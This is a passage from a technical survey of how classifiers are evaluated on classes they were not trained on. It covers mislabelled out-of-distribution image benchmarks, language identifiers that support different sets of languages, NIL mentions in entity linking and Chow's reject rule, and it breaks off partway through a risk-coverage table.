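Over all 11 sets, the average fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. The formula above would predict an even larger fall on Species. The figures for Species imply that the detector accepted roughly 59% of the removed images, not 95%. One likely reason is that some of these images show unseen subtypes of seen classes. For example, Species includes a particular kind of agaric mushroom, and "agaric" is a seen class.

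Vaze and colleagues used two ImageNet tests, the SSB sets, to compare unseen classes far from the seen ones (the easy set) with unseen classes close to them (the hard set). Before cleaning, the false positive rates on the two sets differed by only 3 points, and the AUROC was slightly higher on the hard set (0.927) than on the easy one (0.921). After cleaning, the false positive rates differed by 17 points, and the AUROC was 0.944 on the hard set and 0.986 on the easy one. The mislabelled images had hidden most of the difference in difficulty. The cleaned samples are small, but sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a 17-point gap.

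Cleaning also changed which detector came first on seven of the 11 sets. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the best detectors are often only a few images apart on samples this small. But mislabelled images can also favour the wrong detector. For example, a detector that rejects a badger because of an odd background gets credit if the test wrongly lists the badger as unseen.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 individually checked images from 64 classes. EVA02-L's best false positive rate on it is 16.9%.

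### ImageNet-OOD

NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, so a detector may still be able to pick them out by their style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove that clue as well in *ImageNet-OOD* by taking their unseen classes from ImageNet-21k, the collection of about 21,000 classes that includes ImageNet's usual 1,000. The seen and unseen images therefore went through the same collection process.

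The researchers excluded every category broader or narrower than a seen class, such as "frozen dessert", which could include pictures of the seen class "ice cream". They also excluded all living things, because WordNet categorizes them inconsistently. For example, it doesn't place cattle under herbivores. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the seen ones by eye, which ruled out the viola because it looks like a violin. After another six hours of removing mislabelled images, they had 31,807 images from 637 classes.

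The next table gives AUROC for five of the nine detectors tested, averaged over 13 networks. ViM combines a network's features with its class scores, and ASH-B trims the features before computing a score.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 |

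ASH-B dropped from first place to sixth, and no detector beat the maximum softmax probability by more than 0.009 on ImageNet-OOD. Mislabelled images cannot explain much of this change, since the auditors had removed only 8% of their OpenImage-O sample. The two sets also differ in the source of their images and the classes they cover.

Other results from Yang and colleagues suggest that style is a large part of the explanation. They tested how well the detectors could separate paintings and other renditions of seen classes, taken from ImageNet-R, from ordinary photographs of unseen classes. All nine had an AUROC below 0.5, including 0.480 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.359 for ViM, so they tended to rate a painting of a seen class as less familiar than a photograph of an unseen one. In another example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged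 and its confidence at 98%. ViM rated the original as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62%.

The maximum logit's small lead doesn't reflect better detection of new classes either. It ranked unseen images almost the same as the maximum softmax probability did, but it ranked misclassified images from seen classes higher. This raises its AUROC, which doesn't take into account whether the classifier's predictions are correct. When Yang and colleagues instead measured how well the detectors separated correct predictions from everything else, the maximum softmax probability led by 0.028.

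Excluding ambiguous cases also narrowed the test. ImageNet-OOD contains no animals, so a raccoon dog could never appear in it, and few of its objects could be mistaken by a person for a training class. Its scores are good evidence about clearly different objects photographed in a familiar style, but weak evidence about lookalikes.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k

The ImageNet validation set, which researchers use for the seen classes in these tests, also contains images that show none of the 1,000 classes. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues described Fi-ImageNet-1k, a test set made from such images. One image, labeled "electric ray" in ImageNet, shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish.

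The audit started from the 2,597 images that ReImageNet's annotators left without a class when they relabelled all 50,000 validation images. For each one, two new annotators saw the original label, a description written by a language model, the results of a reverse image search and the seen classes most easily confused with the image. If the two disagreed, a third joined them, and they marked the image as ambiguous unless all three agreed on a verdict.

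| ReImageNet's verdict | Images | Certified as outside the 1,000 classes | Returned to a seen class | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Of the images that ReImageNet's annotators had explicitly marked as belonging to no class, the new annotators found a seen class in 42%. Auditors also make mistakes, so one careful review isn't enough to settle what an image shows.

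The 655 certified images cover 522 different things. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight trained classifiers with 21 detectors each, and the lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%. For eight image-text models, the lowest was 71.8% without negative labels and 51.2% with about 24,600 of them. EVA02-L accepted 16.9% of NINCO and 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD, but 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet-1k. With 655 images, the margin of error is below 4 points, which is too small to explain the difference.

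Seen and unseen images come from the same validation set, so differences in source do little to help a detector tell them apart. But the scores depend heavily on two choices about which images to include.

Rozumnyi and colleagues dropped the 980 ambiguous images from both halves of the test, more than they certified as unseen, although a system in use would receive such images too. EVA02-L's published false positive rate of 65% therefore applies only to images whose identity the annotators could establish. Counting all 980 as unseen, with the same threshold, would give a rate between 26%, if the model rejected every one, and 86%, if it accepted every one.

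The certified images are also unusually easy to confuse with seen classes. Each passed a human check when ImageNet was built, so people had mistaken all of them, about 1.3% of the validation set, for a seen class. In 358 of them, the object is a close relative of the labelled class, such as a different breed or a nearly identical instrument. A wildlife park's cameras would record some lookalikes and some animals that nobody would confuse with the ten known species, so neither EVA02-L's 19% on ImageNet-OOD nor its 65% on the certified images predicts how well a detector would do at the park.

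Errors in the training data may add to the difficulty. If ImageNet's training labels contain similar mistakes, some classifiers will have learned from photographs of Denison barbs labelled as electric rays, and will therefore accept new ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the image-text models also did badly and were not trained on ImageNet's labels.

### Classes that were in the training data

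A test set can have correct image labels and still include classes the system was trained on. In 2017, Xian and colleagues found that six of the ten standard test classes in the animal data set AwA were among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Researchers were using networks trained on ImageNet to compute the image features. The zero-shot methods got no labelled pictures of those six animals, but the networks had already learned to distinguish them, which made the test too easy as a test of new classes.

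A detector's score can also fall because the unseen group includes a class the network was trained on. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on a network that sorts scanned documents by type. The test counted memos as unseen, although the network had trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It correctly gave memos high familiarity scores, but the test counted those scores as errors.

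Balachandran then deleted the memos, retrained the network five times and refitted the detector on the remaining classes. AUROC rose to 0.911. The fault had also affected two standard detectors, whose AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.937 (Mahalanobis distance) and from 0.634 to 0.924 (nearest neighbour). The error came from how this test was built. The researchers who introduced the detector's method had correctly held their unseen class out of training.

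The paper also proposes a way to find such leaks without retraining the network. The auditor trains a linear classifier on labelled examples to separate the supposedly unseen class from the others, then compares its AUROC with those of detectors trained only on the seen classes. If the classifier scores at least 0.95 but the best detector scores below 0.65, the network has learned to distinguish the class but the detectors do not flag it as new. The auditor should then suspect that the class was in the detectors' reference data.

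In trials with known answers, the rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. All 52 cases came from four trained networks, so they are far from independent. On the memos, the rule worked less well with the network's ordinary features, flagging a leak in only two of five runs.

Balachandran also applied the rule to 24 standard pairs of data sets. It flagged one pair, in which the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 was the unseen set. The two sets have closely related classes, and Balachandran attributes the alarm to the difficulty of the pair rather than to a leak. The result suggests that such leaks are rare when the unseen classes come from a separate data set.

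The rule would not have caught the fault in AwA. In 20 of the clean cases, the network had trained on the "unseen" class, and Balachandran had removed it only from the detector's reference data. The best detector's AUROC in those cases was between 0.81 and 1.00, so the class looked new. An auditor has to know what the network trained on to rule out this kind of leak.

### Tuning on the test classes

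Developers can also fit a detector to a test without training on any of its images, by choosing the settings that score best on its unseen classes. Zhang and colleagues found that many researchers had done this. Results on Fi-ImageNet-1k indicate roughly how much knowing the unseen classes could help. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran eight image-text models with different lists of negative labels and averaged the false positive rates.

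| Negative labels | Mean FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| None, best score for each model | 77.8% |
| 5,000 words from WordNet | 74.6% |
| 500 outlier categories from a language model | 70.2% |
| 20 close relatives of each seen class, from a language model | 58.6% |
| The test's own 522 correct labels | 13.8% |

The last row is a bound, and the researchers don't present it as a usable detector. But a developer who keeps revising a list after looking at the test errors gets results closer to that bound, and the gain won't carry over to other unseen classes.

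Rozumnyi and colleagues also chose some of the other settings by their results on the test itself. They used 5,000 WordNet labels instead of the usual 10,000 because that worked better on Fi-ImageNet-1k for seven of the eight models. For the outlier categories, they used the best of three prompts. The worst would have given 83.4% instead of 70.2%, and a different prompt was best on ImageNet-OOD. These choices probably make 51.2% too optimistic as a forecast for new images of the same kind, but they don't weaken the claim that the test is hard, since no combination got below 51% even with favourable settings.

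Picking the best of many detectors has a similar effect. If 21 detectors all had an actual false positive rate of 65% and their errors were independent, the luckiest would score about 3.5 points below that on 655 images. The advantage from luck is smaller in practice, because the detectors are tested on the same images and make many of the same errors. Still, the best detector for each trained classifier beat the runner-up by at most 2.8 points, which is too little to establish a winner.

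The usual safeguard is to tune on one group of unseen classes and test on another. Krumpl and colleagues set aside six non-food classes containing 10,000 images for tuning. Settings that work for non-food objects may not suit the unseen foods in the test, but developers face the same problem when they can't know what will turn up in a factory.

Earlier tuning may also have contributed to the results on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues ran each detector with the settings its developers had used in their ImageNet experiments. If the developers had chosen settings that suited older test sets, some of the gains would disappear on a new one.

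### What "unseen" means after web-scale pretraining

An unseen class is one with no labelled examples in training. This definition is easy to apply to the 13 networks that Yang and colleagues tested, which trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It is much harder to apply to a model like CLIP, because a web photograph captioned "raccoon dog at the zoo" works as a labelled example even though nobody wrote the caption for that purpose. Models such as DINOv3 first learn from huge collections of unlabelled images, so the raccoon dog is unseen by this definition even if the collection included thousands of pictures of it.

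Krumpl and colleagues point out that many modern classifiers are pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, and argue that this may inflate their scores. Rozumnyi and colleagues, like Miller and colleagues, count a class as new if it is not on the list of class names, even if a model saw it in pretraining.

Their results allow a rough check on the inflation argument. If pretraining on ImageNet-21k's labels gives classifiers an advantage on images from that collection, their performance should drop less when the test changes from NINCO to ImageNet-OOD. For the five classifiers with such pretraining, the best FPR@95 rose by between 2 and 9 points. For DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were pretrained on images without labels, it rose by 11 and 20. That fits the argument, but for a ResNet-50 with no pretraining beyond the 1,000 classes, it rose by only 5, from a much worse starting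 point of 59%. The classifiers also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining on those labels. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train the same network twice, with and without the classes in question.

Given the correct names as negative labels, SigLIP2-g, one of the image-text models, accepted only 6.0% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images, compared with 71.8% when it had only the 1,000 seen names. It could evidently match most of these images to their names, so they were hardly new to it. It had failed to reject them because the right names were not on its list.

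For such models, "unlisted" is more accurate than "unseen". A test with unlisted classes can't show how the model would respond to something truly new, such as the first cases of a new disease. To test that, evaluators need images of things nobody had photographed when the training data were collected.

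## Comparing language identifiers that know different languages

A language identifier is a program that labels a piece of text with its language. Researchers and companies run these programs over web pages to collect text for translation systems and language models. Each language is a class, and a program *supports* the languages it has labels for.

Language identifiers differ widely in how many languages they support. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight programs in *CommonLID* and list 99 languages for Google's CLD3, 158 for the older CLD2, 517 for AfroLID, which specializes in African languages, and 1,868 for GlotLID. AfroLID supports over 100 languages that GlotLID lacks, even though GlotLID's list is much longer. The seven programs other than AfroLID share 76 languages, but all eight share only Afrikaans, so no test set suits them all.

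Researchers usually rank identifiers by macro-averaged F1, which weights every language equally. An identifier never outputs a language it doesn't support, so its F1 for that language is zero. Its rank therefore depends heavily on which languages the evaluator includes.

### Four ways to set up the comparison

Evaluators have settled on four practices, which differ in the texts they test and the languages they average over.

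| Practice | Texts in the test | Languages in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Shared languages only | Those in languages that every program supports | The same languages |
| All languages | All | All, with unsupported languages counted as zero |
| Own languages | For each program, those in languages it supports | The same languages |
| All texts, shared average | All | Those that every program supports |

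A comparison of two identifiers, NLLB and OpenLID, illustrates the use of shared languages. NLLB came out of *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a machine-translation project that also produced FLORES-200, a test set of sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages. *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpenLID and compared it with NLLB and CLD3 on FLORES-200. The table gives their F1 scores.

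| Languages in the test | CLD3 | NLLB | OpenLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 that OpenLID supports | – | – | 92.7% |
| 193 that NLLB also supports | – | 95.0% | 95.9% |
| 95 that all three support | 96.8% | 98.5% | 98.9% |

Removing eight Arabic dialects from the test raises OpenLID's score by 3.2 points, although the program is unchanged. Its F1 was at most 48.9% on any Arabic dialect. NLLB has no labels for the eight because its developers merged the varieties of Arabic. Burchell and colleagues suspect that they did so after poor results. If the dialects had stayed in the test, NLLB could have scored at most 95.0 × 193/201, or 91.2%, and OpenLID's lead would have been at least 1.5 points instead of 0.9.

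Whether that penalty for NLLB is fair depends on the label list, as in the Dalmatian example. Egyptian Arabic is an unseen subtype if the list has a single label for Arabic, but an unseen class if the list has separate labels for dialects.

Researchers still compare identifiers on shared languages. *What Language is This?* (2026) presents UniLID, an identifier with a version for 1,940 languages, and, "for a fairer comparison", gives results on the languages that CLD3 covers.

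Dunn (2020), in *Mapping Languages*, scored each program on every language in the test, including those it didn't support. He needed an identifier to build a large collection of web text covering as many languages as possible. On a test with 428 languages, his own program, idNet, had an F1 of 98%, while CLD2 had 8%. On proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages, idNet had 100% and CLD2 97%. Most of the 90-point gap on the larger test therefore comes from languages that CLD2 doesn't support, and Dunn concedes that the comparison is not entirely valid for this reason. It does show that CLD2 could not have built his collection, but the 8% is a poor measure of how well CLD2 separates the languages it supports. Dunn had also trained idNet on other samples from the sources used in the test, which probably helped it.

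Scoring each language identifier only on the languages it supports can reverse the ranking. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight identifiers on five data sets. Averaged over the five, LangDetect ranked last when scored on all languages and first when scored only on those it supports. On one of the data sets, FLORES-200, its F1 was 21.4% on all languages and 99.7% on the 44 it supports. GlotLID's F1 rose only from 93.3% to 95.7%, because it supports nearly all the languages in FLORES-200.

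Ojo and colleagues warn that this practice inflates the scores of programs that know few languages. It removes the texts they would mislabel, and the remaining languages tend to be widely used, with plenty of training data. LangDetect's 99.7% is useful to someone whose texts are all in its 44 languages, but it isn't evidence that LangDetect is better than GlotLID, which was scored on a harder test.

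### GlotLID's two conditions

Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) use the fourth practice in *GlotLID* and compare it with a fully restricted test. They trained GlotLID on 1,832 languages but claim good results for only 1,665.

Their decision rule works with any identifier that produces probabilities. For a text s, the identifier gives each language l a probability P(l | s). The evaluator chooses a set B of candidate languages and a threshold θ. The rule returns the language in B with the highest probability, or "undetermined" if that probability is below θ.

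Kargaran and colleagues apply this rule by comparing GlotLID with one other program at a time. The shared languages are those that both programs support and the test contains.

- In **SET!**, the test includes only texts in the shared languages, and B contains only those languages.
- In **SET?**, the test includes every text, and B contains every language the program was trained on.

Under both conditions, they average F1 over the shared languages. The next table shows the results on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), with θ set to zero so that the programs always output a language. FT176 is a widely used identifier that covers 176 languages.

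| Program compared with GlotLID | Shared languages | SET!, program | SET!, GlotLID | SET?, program | SET?, GlotLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD3 | 100 | 92.2% | 95.2% | 54.4% | 86.8% |
| FT176 | 124 | 73.9% | 92.7% | 56.6% | 86.8% |
| OpenLID | 159 | 88.1% | 92.6% | 64.5% | 84.8% |
| NLLB | 172 | 85.4% | 92.5% | 64.1% | 84.7% |

GlotLID leads CLD3 by 3 points in the restricted test and by 32 in the unrestricted one. The gap widens because CLD3 mislabels texts in languages it doesn't support as languages it does, which lowers its scores on the supported languages. The unsupported languages don't lower its average directly, because the average excludes them.

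The two conditions differ in both the texts and the labels, so a change in score could come from either. CLD3 has almost the same labels in both conditions, covering 100 languages in SET! and 103 in SET?, so nearly all of its 38-point fall must come from the extra texts. GlotLID goes from 100 languages to 1,832, so its 8-point fall could come from the extra texts, the extra labels or both. Separating the two effects would require testing GlotLID on the shared texts with all its labels, and on all the texts with only the shared labels.

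The extra texts lower F1 by lowering precision. CLD3 recognizes about as many of the texts in its own languages as before, but it must also assign one of its labels to each text in a language it doesn't know. The UDHR test covers at least 374 languages. If each supplied the same number of texts and CLD3 spread them evenly over 100 labels, each label would receive 3.74 times as many texts as its language supplied. With a recall of 92%, precision would be 0.92 / 3.74, or 25%, and F1 would be 39%. The actual average F1 is higher, at 54.4%, probably because the errors are concentrated in the labels for related languages, and other labels receive few.

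Scores barely differ between the two conditions when an identifier supports most of the languages in the test. On FLORES-200, OpenLID scored 92.3% in both, and NLLB scored 95.0% in SET! and 94.7% in SET?. CLD3, which supports only about half the languages in that test, fell from 95.2% to 75.3%.

Kargaran and colleagues consider SET! unrealistically easy because people who clean web text don't know in advance which languages it contains, which is a good reason to keep all the texts. But SET? doesn't predict how well CLD3 would do on the web either. Nearly three quarters of the languages in the UDHR test are outside CLD3's list, and each supplies a similar amount of text, whereas most web text is in a few large languages. A confidence threshold doesn't remove much of the interference, since requiring a probability of at least 0.7 raised CLD3's F1 only from 54.4% to 61.8%.

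The false positive rates in the same comparison are hard to use because they were probably miscalculated. For every program in SET!, the published rate is almost exactly one divided by the number of shared languages, even though the F1 scores differ widely.

An earlier study, *Hope Speech Detection* (Palakodety, KhudaBukhsh and Carbonell, 2020), compared its own method with a standard identifier on 200 YouTube comments in English and Hindi. Because its method chose only from the languages in the collection, the study also tested a "fair" version of the standard identifier, changed only so that it could return just those languages. The standard identifier's accuracy was 48% with or without this restriction. Restricting the languages helps only if it rules out wrong answers the identifier would otherwise give, and this identifier mistook Hindi in Roman letters for English, which was still allowed.

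### CommonLID and the effect of coverage

For CommonLID, volunteers labelled 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues gave each identifier two scores, one averaged over the languages it supports and one averaged over all 109. The last column of the table is the score on supported languages multiplied by class coverage, the number of supported languages divided by 109.

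| Program | Languages supported, out of 109 | F1, supported languages | F1, all 109 | F1 on supported × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| NLLB | 74 | 72.6% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| OpenLID | 76 | 68.0% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| CLD3 | 55 | 66.2% | 34.3% | 33.4% |
| Franc | 70 | 61.3% | 39.3% | 39.4% |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 57.8% | 46.4% | 45.6% |
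| AfroLID | 23 | 43.5% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

CLD2 leads on supported languages, but GlotLID leads on all 109. CLD2 supports only 68 of the 109, so it would need an average F1 of 96.8% on those 68 to match GlotLID's overall 60.4%.

Multiplying a model's average score on the languages it supports by the share of languages it supports gives its average over all languages, because each unsupported language adds zero to the total. GlotLID averages 68.6 on the 96 languages it supports, so its average over all 109 is 68.6 × 96/109, or 60.4. Six of the eight averages calculated this way match the published scores to within rounding.

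The product is too low for CLD3 and FUN-LangID, in each case by about the amount that one more language with an F1 of 80% or higher would add. The scoring program may have given credit for a language that was missing from the coverage count. Language codes can cause such mismatches. CLD3, for example, uses an outdated code for Hebrew.

The formula also fails if the evaluator removes texts in unsupported languages before calculating the score on supported ones, because this removes the false positives those texts cause. Ojo and colleagues did this when they evaluated CLD3 on FLORES-200. CLD3 scored 95.5% on the 80 supported languages, so the formula gives 38.0% for all 201 languages, but the actual score was 33.4%. The close match in CommonLID implies that its score on supported languages still counts false positives from texts in unsupported ones.

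CommonLID gives every language equal weight, although the amount of text varies from a single line of Polish to 43,189 lines of Uzbek. Recognizing that one line of Polish can change a program's score by 0.9 points. The 0.2-point gap between CLD2 and NLLB on all 109 languages is therefore too small to show which is better.

### Shared languages and the missing consensus

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also pooled CommonLID with five other test sets and evaluated programs on their shared languages, which they judged the fairest direct comparison. GlotLID came first on the 76 core languages with 91.6%, ahead of CLD2 with 84.7% and OpenLID with 78.5%. On the 1,351 languages that GlotLID shares with FUN-LangID, GlotLID scored 87.8% and FUN-LangID scored 76.3%.

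These results are consistent with CLD2's lead in CommonLID on the languages it supports, because CommonLID uses different texts. The pooled tests include Bible translations, and GlotLID's training data for many of its rarer languages comes mainly from the Bible. GlotLID's lead may therefore be smaller on new kinds of text.

The choice of shared languages also affects the gap between two programs. On a smaller sample of the pooled texts, OpenAI's GPT-5 was 1.7 points behind GlotLID on the 76 core languages, but 19.7 points behind on the 1,351. A language is in the core only if seven developers chose to support it, so most core languages have plenty of text.

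Ortiz Suarez and colleagues prefer to compare programs on the languages they share, but they write that it is "unclear how to compare them fairly" and name no clear winner. They add that covering more languages is not always better, because a program that labels rare languages badly produces poor collections of text. A program that covers fewer languages more reliably may be the better choice for some uses.

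*AfroScope* (2026) introduces identifiers for African languages and describes language coverage as a major cause of the differences between programs. GlotLID's training collection lacks 171 of the language entries across the paper's seven test sets, while AfroScope's lacks 31. On two broad test sets, the AfroScope models had an average F1 of 75.3%, compared with 67.3% for models trained on other data. These averages don't show how much of the 8-point lead comes from having more labels and how much from recognizing the same languages better.

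Retraining the programs on the same data would separate the effect of the learning procedure from that of the language list. *What Language is This?* does this for the systems trained for the study, so they all know the same languages. This compares learning procedures well, but it doesn't measure how well a downloaded program works with its original language list.

### Labels that cover only part of a language

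A count of supported languages can overstate what a program recognizes. The identifier that Palakodety and colleagues tested supports Hindi, but it failed on Hindi in Roman letters, which made up more than half of the comments they studied. Romanized Hindi was in effect an unseen subtype of a supported class.

GlotLID has a similar gap in Cherokee. None of its Cherokee training texts used the Cherokee syllabary, the language's own script, so it labelled many sentences in that script as Mandarin. If an evaluator counts Cherokee as a supported language, these labels are errors. If the evaluator instead treats each combination of language and script as a separate class, GlotLID doesn't support Cherokee in the syllabary, and a comparison on shared languages would leave those sentences out.

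Even the language labels are hard to match. FT176 uses the code "als" for Alemannic German, while the international standard assigns it to Tosk Albanian. Some tests label a text "Chinese" where others distinguish Mandarin from Yue. When a test had only the broader label, Kargaran and colleagues merged the narrower answers into it. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues matched codes automatically and acknowledge that this can miss comparable labels. Two evaluators can therefore calculate different class coverage for the same program and test.

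Sometimes the text doesn't determine the language. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set for difficult cases, gives the example "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. An identifier that supports only Czech will get this sentence right if the evaluator labelled it Czech and wrong if the evaluator labelled it Slovak.

### What mislabelled text does to a corpus

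Text in an unsupported language usually ends up in the collection for a related language. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) ran an identifier for 224 languages over about 100 billion web documents. Most of the text it labelled Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. The identifier had labels for Kazakh and Kyrgyz, but its training data included them only in Cyrillic. Caswell and colleagues call such languages "out-of-model cousins".

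The identifier had achieved a median F1 of 96.8% on text held out from its training data. But when people checked the web collections from this line of work, they found that for many less common languages, only around 5% of the text was in the right language. Text in unsupported languages caused only some of these errors. Half of the supposed Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, consisted of English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times. Other collections were filled with computer code, badly converted PDFs and decorative characters.

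A shared-language test would not have revealed the Uyghur problem. If the evaluator removes all Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, none of it can be mislabeled as Uyghur, so the label's precision looks much higher than it will be on the web.

Even when a program supports both a common language and a rare relative, the common-language texts it mislabels as the rare language can outnumber those it labels correctly, as explained earlier for rare classes. Kargaran and colleagues showed this with Tibetan and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. When the test had equal amounts of text in each language, 91% of the texts that GlotLID labelled Dzongkha were correct. When they included 100 copies of the Tibetan texts, only 9% were. According to *CHALIS*, mistaking a less common language for a more prominent relative is among the most frequent errors in web collections.

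These errors harm two groups of speakers. A developer who trains a translation system on the "Uyghur" collection gives Uyghur speakers a system that has learned mostly from other languages. People who write Kazakh in Arabic script are harmed because their text is labelled Uyghur, so anyone searching for Kazakh will not find it. Burchell and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which a significant fraction of the collections had less than half their sentences in the right language. One consequence, which the audit called "representation washing", is that the collections make technology appear to serve these languages better than it does.

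A larger neural network that also learned from unlabelled text raised the median precision of Caswell and colleagues' collections from 5.5% to 71.2%. Covering more languages also helps, because a program with a label for Kazakh in Arabic script can use that label instead of a wrong one. Kargaran and colleagues give this as a reason for training on all 1,832 languages, even those they don't claim to identify well.

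### Blaming the program or leaving out the speaker

Counting unsupported languages as zero penalizes an identifier for gaps that may not matter to its users. A company that handles only English, French and German texts loses nothing if its identifier lacks other languages. This scoring can also reward developers for adding languages that their identifiers recognize badly. Adding ten languages with an F1 of 20% each raises an identifier's average over CommonLID's 109 languages by up to 1.8 points, but the identifier may then wrongly assign some of the new labels to large amounts of text in other languages.

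Organizations that use a language identifier often can't control which languages they receive. If someone writes to a help line without knowing that their language is unsupported, the identifier will label the message as another language, and the help line may reply in that language.

Shared-language tests leave such senders out, and adding another program can only shorten the list of languages or leave it unchanged. The program with the fewest languages therefore limits which people's texts are used to score all the others. Burchell and colleagues note a related problem in their own work, which is that the choice of languages to cover may reinforce power imbalances. Their comparison still follows the usual practice of dropping the languages that a competitor lacks.

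If a company knows which languages it will receive, it should restrict both the texts and the labels to those languages, as with the bird app. *GlotCC* (2024), a paper on a web corpus for minority languages, includes documentation for GlotLID that recommends limiting its answers when the languages are known. Someone collecting text from the open web should keep every text and every label. Evaluators can judge the developers' methods by comparing programs on the languages they share, preferably after retraining the programs on the same data.

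One score can't serve all these purposes. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues publish the scores on supported languages and on all languages, along with the number of languages supported, so readers can choose. But even their score on all 109 languages leaves out many speakers. They used existing identifiers and collections to find web pages for the volunteers to label, because checking random pages for a rare language would have taken far too long. Some volunteers could label very little because the researchers had found few documents in their languages. Languages that no identifier supports were therefore the least likely to enter the test, so the average can't measure how badly the programs work for those speakers.

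### The same problem in entity linking

Entity linking is the task of finding the names in a text and connecting each to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia. For example, a linker should connect "Paris" to the city, the person or the mythical prince, depending on the sentence. Some names refer to people or things with no entry. Researchers call these *NIL mentions*, and a linker should leave them unlinked.

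Many evaluations leave out NIL mentions. *Multilingual Entity Linking Using Dense Retrieval* (2024) reports that researchers often don't consider them. Its own data sets contain none, so its systems can treat every name as having an entry.

Bast, Hertel and Prange (2023), in *A Fair and In-Depth Evaluation of Existing End-to-End Entity Linking Systems*, keep NIL mentions in the test and count a false positive whenever a system links one to an entry. In their five test sets, the share of NIL mentions ranged from 1% in KORE50, a set of hand-written sentences, to 20% in AIDA-CoNLL, a widely used collection of news articles. They found that the linker REL was very good at finding names but often linked NIL mentions to the wrong entry.

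Suppose a linker finds every name, correctly links those that have an entry, and wrongly links those that don't (NIL mentions). On AIDA-CoNLL, its precision would be 80% and its recall 100%, for an F1 of 89%. Removing the NIL mentions would raise its F1 to 100%. On KORE50, removing them would raise its F1 by only half a point.

Entity linkers can also have knowledge bases of different sizes, just as language identifiers can know different languages. A linker with a larger knowledge base may correctly link a name that the test's creators marked as NIL because their own knowledge base lacked it. To make this less likely, Bast and colleagues labelled their two new test sets with entries from Wikidata, which has about ten times as many entries as Wikipedia. Even so, 13% of the mentions in one set and 18% in the other had no entry.

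## Letting the classifier decline inputs, and whose inputs it declines

An entity linker can leave a name unlinked, and GlotLID's decision rule can return "undetermined". Developers of such systems have to decide how much confidence to require before the system answers. This threshold determines how many wrong answers users receive, how many inputs go to a person instead, and sometimes whose inputs those are.

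### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). In the version that *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) describes, the designer assigns one cost to a wrong answer and another to declining. The system declines whenever the expected cost of answering is higher than the cost of declining. If p is the probability that the top class is right, the system answers when

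(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of declining

Suppose a wrong species name costs a wildlife park £5 in wasted ranger time, and paying a person to look at a photograph costs £1. The system should answer when p, the probability that its name is correct, is above 0.8, so that the chance of error is below one in five. At p = 0.9, answering has an expected cost of £0.50, so the system answers. At p = 0.7, the expected cost is £1.50, so declining is cheaper. If a wrong name cost £50, the system would need p above 0.98 to answer.

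Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the way the reject rate changes with the threshold. Suppose the park raises the highest acceptable chance of error from 10% to 12%, and the system then answers another 3% of all photographs. Each of these has a chance of error between 10% and 12%, so the new errors make up about 0.33% of all photographs. Adding up such steps, starting from a threshold of zero, gives the total error rate without any labelled photographs.

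Both results depend on correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can compensate for a classifier that is overconfident about badgers and underconfident about foxes.

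Rules that use the classifier's probabilities to decide when to decline don't solve the problem of unseen classes. Suppose the classifier gives "badger" a probability of 0.88, but a third of the photographs that look like this one show raccoon dogs, which it wasn't trained on. The 0.88 applies only if the animal belongs to one of the trained classes, so the actual chance that "badger" is right is two thirds of 0.88, or 0.59. The park's system estimates the expected cost of answering at £0.60 and answers, but the actual expected cost is about £2.07.

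### A risk-coverage curve for ten photographs

Many users can't quantify the harm of an error, so researchers often test a system at every threshold. They rank the inputs by the system's confidence, highest first, and let it answer only the first, then the first two, and so on. Each time, they record the error rate among the answered inputs. The results form the risk-coverage curve introduced earlier, where "coverage" is the answer rate.

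The table does this for two classifiers. Classifier A names eight of ten photographs correctly and classifier B seven. Each has its own confidence ranking.

| Photographs answered | A's newest answer | A's error rate | B's newest answer | B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 100% | Right | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 50% | Right | 0% |
| 3 | Right | 33% | Right | 0% |
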